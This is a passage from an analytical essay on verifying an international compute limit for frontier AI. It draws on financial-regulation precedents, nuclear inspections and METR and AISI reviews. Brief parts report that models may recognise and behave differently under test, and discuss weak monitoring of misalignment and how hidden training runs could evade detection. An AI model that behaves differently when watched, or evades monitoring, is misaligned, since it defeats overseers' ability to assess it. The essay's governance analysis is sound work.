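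An institute can quietly be lenient in many ways. It can accept a company's doubtful claim that a job was customer service, or take a year to ask about it. It can also approve every licence application and leave its country in full compliance, because the rule as stated only requires a licence. To prevent this, members would have to agree on the conditions for a licence and publish how many applications each institute refused.

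Some developers offer outside evaluators as a partial remedy. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give teams of evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. His example was METR, an American research group that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. AI companies could not revoke the authority of a national institute with legal powers, though its staff could easily have the same social ties.

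An inspectorate would probably do better here, as the ECB did in the euro area. But the ECB still had to borrow most of its inspectors from national authorities, and an AI inspectorate would have to recruit from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for AI companies or hope to.

### What foreign reviewers could see and publish

Officials from other institutes would then review the home institute's work. They could pick some declared runs at random, recalculate the number of operations and check that the institute had asked sensible questions. They could also give every institute the same invented logs and compare their answers, much as the Basel Committee did with its common set of borrowers.

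Companies would resist showing their records to foreigners, and METR's experience gives some idea of how much they might hold back. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR's staff had at least seen the evidence. An American government might not let Chinese officials see such evidence at all, and a Chinese government is at least as likely to refuse American officials.

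The difficulty depends on the subject, however. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed the danger of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from marked exceptions, the published version omits nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is a more sensitive commercial secret.

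A compute check requires disclosing fairly few secrets. A rival could learn from the number of chip-hours how large a run was, but little about how to copy it. The parameters, training data and code are much more valuable, so a home institute might examine those itself and pass on only the hardware logs. Foreign reviewers could then repeat the calculation based on the logs but not the one based on the withheld material, so they couldn't tell whether the home institute had compared the two honestly.

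Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects. A network could add a grade for the institute. It could also adopt METR's practice of stating whether the company redacted anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. That would at least stop a government from presenting a review as clean when half the evidence was missing.

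An inspectorate would meet much the same resistance. Its staff would also come from rival countries, and a company that fears leaks would have little reason to trust them more because they work for an international body. A treaty could oblige governments to grant access, but they could still refuse, as Iran has.

### Secret government projects

In the steps so far, the government has been at worst a lax enforcer, but it could also break the limit itself by training a model in a military data centre. The home institute would probably have no authority there, and might not know the project existed. The legal record would not help either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* leaves out defence partly because defence rules are often unpublished, so their absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence."

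A network would have almost no way to confirm that a member government was secretly breaking the limit. Regulators in other countries could compare chip sales with the chips that appear in declared data centres, and their countries' intelligence agencies could look for large new sites with heavy power use. But if they found such a site, the only official they could ask about it would work for the government they suspected.

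An inspectorate would do better if it had the right to visit undeclared sites and the government honoured that right. It would still have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because a training run leaves no physical residue like the uranium traces inspectors found in Iran. The operator can delete the logs and use the same chips to serve ordinary users afterwards. Inspectors would have to arrive during the run or find records the operator had failed to delete.

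### Why a fixed ceiling loses its meaning

Even perfect enforcement would not make the limit last. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

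10^26 ÷ 6^2 = 2.8 × 10^24

in two years. With the same chips as before, and the same 58 days, a developer would need far less equipment:

| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 58-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,300 | 12 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,400 | 2 megawatts |

A site that draws 70 megawatts is hard to conceal, but one that draws 2 megawatts looks like any other small data centre. Finding small sites is as much a problem for international inspectors as for a network of national regulators, because both have to decide where to look.

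The ceiling may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer operations. Kaplan adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. If the hypothetical agreement had been in force in 2026, Anthropic could have trained most of that year's models without applying for a licence.

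backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, thought the news looked really bad for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than expected and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less worried. The claim covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut that by a factor of three, so an equally capable model would still need about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate that the most dangerous models may also be the biggest.

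The rate of progress is also uncertain. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed performance fell about tenfold every two years, which would put the two-year figure at 10^25 instead of 2.8 × 10^24. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much faster rate, sixtyfold a year, among developers who are catching up. At that rate, the figure in the last row of the table would be reached within the first year. A commenter objects that the estimate relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing power.

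Small projects may also benefit less from efficiency gains than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that, when extrapolated to the largest runs, 91% of the gains come from two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both helped large runs much more than small ones. Assuming a constant sixfold rate could therefore exaggerate what a hidden project with 1,400 chips would achieve.

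Members could lower the ceiling as methods improve. California's and New York's laws use 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, 机器之心 reports. A developer with 5,000 of the chips above would reach the lower figure in 58 days. The ceiling could also fall automatically by a fixed factor each year, which would avoid the years of negotiation that Basel standards take. But each reduction would extend the rules to more companies and universities, many of them doing harmless work, and after a few years the institutes would be licensing much of the industry.

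A limit on a company's total research computing, as in Dean and Larsen's scheme, might stay useful for longer than a limit on single runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Checking a total limit would be more subjective, though, because auditors would have to decide which computing jobs make models more capable. The limit would still miss some discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that some algorithmic advances take very few operations to develop, although testing them can require many chips.

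### Testing capability instead of counting operations

The alternative is to limit what a model can do. A capability test addresses the danger directly, and more efficient training methods do not make the limit obsolete, but a test of the finished model comes after the training run. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and says the company was already using the strongest one internally. A test tied to public release would have come too late to address any risk from that internal use.

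In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which developers can calculate earlier, before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (149 against 137). A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can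 evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in how any limit works, but the scores support the objection.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Officials could check whether a model is above a ceiling without equal units, but they would need them to decide how far below a dangerous level to set the ceiling. The institutes in the AI network have also obtained quite different scores for the same model, depending on how hard each team worked to get good answers from it.

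The results also depend on how much access the testers have. Mehta proposes weighting the hours that experts spend attacking a model by their level of access. An hour would count in full if they could examine the model's internals, and as 0.2 hours if they could only send it questions. A foreign institute could usually only send questions, so under these illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of its testing would count the same as 200 hours with full access.

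METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much expert outsiders can establish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited abilities also weakens as models become more capable.

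The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official with only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

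Two other METR reviews were also mixed. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's February models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again rated the risk as low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A licensing decision needs a yes or a no, and the reviewers could not say definitively whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

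Outside evaluators' access to AI developers is improving. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same internal access as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Other evaluators are due to follow.

Even with better access, tests can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model the British institute examined before release usually considered that it might be under test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

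An inspectorate could insist on access to the full model and time to examine it, which a foreign institute might not get, but it would have no better tests to run. Under either arrangement, a compute threshold may be more practical as a way to decide which models officials must test, as the EU does with its threshold of 10^25 operations, than as a limit. Errors in the count would then matter less, because a model just above the threshold would be tested rather than banned. Officials would still have to keep lowering the threshold, and a developer that hid its training run would avoid the test as well.

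## Where the financial precedents hold for AI and where they break down

Financial regulators have tried most of the arrangements that governments might use to check compliance with a limit on frontier AI, and some have worked much better than others. The table compares the financial cases with the network of AI institutes.

| Case | Binding national rule | Legal powers | Rules reviewed | Outcomes tested | Penalty | Largest members complied | Time taken |
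|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 capital accord | Yes | Yes | No | No | Feared loss of access to New York and London | Yes at first, but Japan later only on paper | 5 years from agreement to deadline |
| Basel III | In most members | Yes | Yes | Once, in 2013 | A low grade | Partly | Up to 9 years so far, with 47% of members finished |
| FSB reviews | Varies by policy | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Public naming, used on Venezuela and Libya | Partly | 12 years between the two Swiss reviews |
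| IOSCO memorandum | Yes | Yes, as a condition of entry | Yes, on entry | No | Loss of votes and posts | Yes | 8 years to reach 67 signatories |
| FATF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listing, which may drive away foreign money | Partly, with no listing of the US or China | About 3 years for a typical listing |
| ECB supervision | Yes | Yes | Not by peers | Yes | Fines and loss of licence for banks | Yes | 2.5 years from decision to start |
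| AI institutes | No | Only in the EU and South Korea | No | Of models, not of members | None | No limit to comply with | 2 years of joint tests so far |

The largest members complied when they wanted what the arrangement offered (such as IOSCO's help in fraud cases), when they had largely written the rule themselves (as with the 1988 Basel accord), or when they had given the job to a central body. They complied less reliably when a standard was expensive for their own banks.

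### Why networks succeed at some tasks and fail at others

This is roughly what we would expect from Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). Verdier argues that networks do well when every member gains from a common approach. They tend to fail when some countries would lose from the chosen rule, or when a member can gain by quietly breaking it. He was responding to a more hopeful literature, including Slaughter's (2004) claim that networks could create "a genuine global rule of law without centralized global institutions".

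Regulators answer to their own legislatures and industries, so they bargain for domestic interests rather than global ones. A government negotiating a treaty can concede fishing rights in return for better trade terms, but a bank supervisor has only bank rules to offer. Members of regulator networks therefore tend to weaken the standard or accept whatever the most powerful countries want. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), Verdier notes that securities regulators in developed markets cooperate well against fraud. But offshore centres profit from secrecy, and powerful countries had to use other bodies to coerce them into cooperating.

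*The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) divides the networks' work into five aims. The last column gives the closest AI equivalents.

| Aim | Record in finance | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Help one another enforce national law | Largely successful | Getting logs from a data centre abroad |
| Harmonise rules so that firms can work across borders | Largely successful | Common methods for testing models |
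| Make reluctant countries regulate better | Poor | Getting a country to restrain its own developers |
| Raise safety standards together | Poor, apart from the 1988 accord | A ceiling on training compute |
| Keep promises that later become costly | Poor | A pause that holds when one side is about to pull ahead |

Bank failures show why the last aim is so difficult. If a global bank fails, its creditors would probably recover more in total if one country handled all its assets. But a country where the bank's assets exceed local claims can do better by keeping those assets. Everyone foresees this, so nobody believes a promise to hand them over. American law, for instance, uses a foreign bank's assets in the United States to pay the creditors of its American branch first.

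Verdier also argues that regulators, large financial firms and the most powerful governments can each block a standard in practice, so one of them has to push for it and the others have to at least tolerate it. Joint tests of AI models meet this condition easily, because the institutes gain expertise and the companies get free advice. A ceiling on training, however, would cost the leading companies a great deal. Governments have sometimes overridden the financial industry just after a crisis, as they did in the 1980s, but in Verdier's account the industry then slowly regains its influence and regulators relax the rules.

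### Whether good compliance means much

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their regulatory agreements, even without enforcement. They doubt that this makes enforcement unnecessary, because states choose which agreements to sign and mostly choose undemanding ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. A school board member wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless.

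They call an agreement deep if it requires states to do much more than they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier punishment. In their model, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a while. In simplified form, a country keeps the agreement if

one-off gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of suspension × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …),

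with one term in the brackets for each period of suspension. The 0.95 reflects a slight preference for benefits now over benefits later. The brackets come to 1.85 for a suspension of two periods and 19 for a permanent one. In their example, a suspension of two periods is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%, but even a permanent one can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes blame most breaches of international rules on vague wording, weak administration or events that governments can't control, and they recommend help over punishment. Critics dispute this view, but parts of the financial record fit it. Indonesia corrected its rules after reviewers identified the gaps, and dozens of securities regulators seem to have obtained new laws after IOSCO told them what was missing. The EU's derivatives exemption does not fit, since lawmakers kept it for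 years knowing that it broke the standard.

By the same reasoning, friendly cooperation among AI institutes is little evidence of how they would enforce a limit. A ceiling above anything developers plan to train would get perfect compliance, but that would not prove that a strict ceiling would hold. The high ceiling might still be worth having, because it would start the reporting and a later agreement could lower it.

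### The case for soft law, and the 2008 crisis

Brummer (2010), in *How International Financial Law Works (and How it Doesn't)*, argues that informal financial standards are more coercive than they look, because a country that ignores them can lose its reputation, investors and standing in international bodies. Brummer accepts that these pressures have serious flaws, but considers a global financial regulator impractical and would rather use transparency to make national authorities bear more of the consequences of their decisions. Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, argues more modestly that networks complement treaties instead of replacing them. He says they make treaties easier to negotiate, fill gaps where treaties are politically impossible, and help weak governments build the capacity to comply.

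David Zaring replied to Verdier in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that critics should compare networks with actual treaties, many of which have broad membership and achieve little. He also saw nothing wrong with agreements that benefit everyone, since that is why people sign most contracts. Zaring (2016) later pointed out that almost every sizeable bank in the world now has to hold similar reserves and faces similar oversight.

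The 2008 financial crisis is strong evidence against the idea that investors enforce safety standards. Before the crisis, the Basel Committee had adopted Basel II, which let large banks rely more on their own estimates of risk. Verdier attributes this change mainly to lobbying by the banks. The largest American investment banks were under a looser regime based on Basel II, which did not limit their overall borrowing as the rules for ordinary American banks did. The investment banks borrowed more and earned more, and then all of them failed, merged or needed government help. Verdier adds that if investors did demand enough capital, governments would not need capital rules.

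Zaring conceded that the networks did very little during the crisis itself. The Basel Committee was nearly silent, IOSCO promised further study, and the G20 leaders organised most of the international response. The leaders then gave the networks more work, including Basel III and a broader mandate for the FSB. This sequence best fits Raustiala's account, because the networks were useful for carrying out decisions politicians had already made.

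The crisis does not show that an inspectorate would have done better. Inspectors who checked compliance with Basel II would have approved banks that were following a bad rule, and the national supervisors who missed the danger already had full access to the banks. In 2013 Verdier thought the system might gradually move towards binding rules and international oversight. The euro area did move that way, but the global networks are still informal.

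### Who would copy an American or Chinese limit

Simmons asks whether other countries gain by copying a rule and whether their refusal harms the country that set it. The answers depend on which limit is placed on AI. Suppose the United States banned the release of any model that had not passed a safety test. Other countries might copy the ban, because foreign customers may prefer tested models and their companies want to sell in America. They would gain much less by copying a ceiling on training compute. Each country that accepts the ceiling raises the value of a more capable model from a country outside the agreement. Simmons describes the same effect with economic sanctions, which raise the profits of anyone willing to defy them.

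In both cases a country's refusal would do harm, because people anywhere can use a model that its developer releases openly or that someone steals, and the country that refused might also take the lead in AI. A ceiling therefore resembles the rules on money laundering, which spread mainly through political pressure. A release test is closer to the rules on bank capital, but Verdier's argument about investors applies to it too. Customers want capable models, and much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so governments that adopted the test only to win customers would have little reason to enforce it strictly.

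Simmons's assumption that the dominant country will keep its rule was plausible in finance. Around 2000 the American stock market made up nearly half of the world's total by value, and about 85% of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. But in AI, a government that feared losing its lead could easily drop its limit once a rival ignored it. The United States and China would then have to act together, and market power would mainly help bring in other countries.

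### Harm that nobody can undo, and reviews that take years

A bank can fall below its minimum capital ratio for months without failing, and if it fails, a government can usually contain the damage with money. A single AI model that helped someone release a pathogen could do harm that no later penalty would repair. This difference is the best argument for an inspectorate with access before and during training.

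Governments can reply by leaving a margin, so that the first breach is a warning. If officials expected danger at 10^27 operations, they might set the ceiling at 10^26. But at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold margin lasts

log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

A Basel review takes about a year, so most of the margin would be gone before reviewers had finished checking a single country.

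Slow reviews also make cheating more profitable. Treat each period in the tariff model as a year, and suppose that a cheater gains every year until the others notice, after which the agreement ends for good:

| Years until others notice | Largest yearly gain from cheating that the threat can deter, relative to the yearly loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 times |
| 3 | 6 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times |

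The Basel Committee's reviews of the main European and American capital rules will be about 15 years apart.

Networks do not have to be this slow, though. Securities regulators answer individual requests as they arrive, so ASIC could get its evidence from abroad within months. Mehta would track AI capabilities over weeks or a few quarters, revise the reporting format at least once a year, and tighten controls immediately if a model crossed an agreed danger threshold. This needs standing legal authority, since a legislature can't pass a new law for each change. An inspectorate would need the same authority, and might have to renegotiate a treaty to get it.

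### Rivals that treat AI as a security matter

American and Chinese officials work together in the Basel Committee and the FSB, where they rarely have to reveal anything of military value. AI is different because the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Hatz discusses Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

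Security concerns can also take a subject away from regulators. When powerful governments began to worry about money laundering and terrorist financing, they moved work on these problems from broad financial networks to smaller groups that they could control more easily, including FATF. Responsibility for a serious limit on AI might likewise pass from the AI institutes to defence ministries and intelligence agencies. Defenders of networks can answer that checking a compute ceiling reveals few secrets, but a capability test requires access to the model.

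None of the financial networks has imposed a serious penalty on the United States or China. In AI, however, each country could punish the other by abandoning the limit, as countries do in the tariff model. The network would only have to supply believable evidence. But this punishment restarts the race that the limit was meant to prevent, so a government might overlook small breaches to avoid it. Hatz describes a harsher threat, proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power deters the other from seeking dominance by being able to attack its AI infrastructure. This threat could work, but it would be very dangerous if the evidence behind it were wrong.

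### The advantage of having few developers to watch

AI is easier to supervise than banking in at least one respect, which is that far fewer companies are involved. The ECB directly supervised 129 banking groups in 2016, while six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. If only a dozen companies in the world could train a model above the ceiling, foreign reviewers could examine every large training run, and how the home institute had handled it, rather than a sample. That would be a real test of outcomes, and more than any Basel team attempts.

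Mehta suggests putting the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage in a special category with extra rules, modelled on those for the largest banks. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, and the institutes could concentrate their few experts on the companies in that category.

The advantage of having few companies to regulate may not last, because more efficient training will let more companies reach dangerous capabilities. With few countries involved, each refusal to take part also matters more. The Basel Committee can carry on without Russia, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States or China.

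### Mixed designs

Governments could combine the two models. The smallest change would be to give a network the power to list countries, as FATF does. Institutes would grade how well each country enforced the limit, and the network would name those that failed. Chip makers and cloud companies might then avoid them, as some banks avoid countries on the grey list. A government could not block its own listing if the network excluded each country from decisions about its own grade, as the Basel Committee does. Listing might work well on smaller countries that import their chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of them, or on China, which already faces American export controls.

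Reciprocal inspection is more promising between rivals. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Inspectors from a rival country have every reason to look hard, which removes the leniency that weakens peer review among friends. The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement under New START, a 2010 treaty that allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. But inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Either side can end such an arrangement when relations are at their worst, which is when both would most want to know what AI systems the other was training.

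The third design is an inspectorate built on national authorities, as nuclear safeguards already are. Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them and makes independent measurements. For AI, national institutes would collect the logs of large training runs, and a small international staff would recalculate some of them and visit data centres. The ECB relies on national staff in much the same way.

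This design would catch lax institutes more often than peer review would, and it would need far fewer international inspectors than a body that did all the work itself. It would still require a treaty, and a government could shut the inspectors out, as Iran has done. It would also depend on national institutes that can compel companies to produce the logs, which the American and British institutes cannot yet do.
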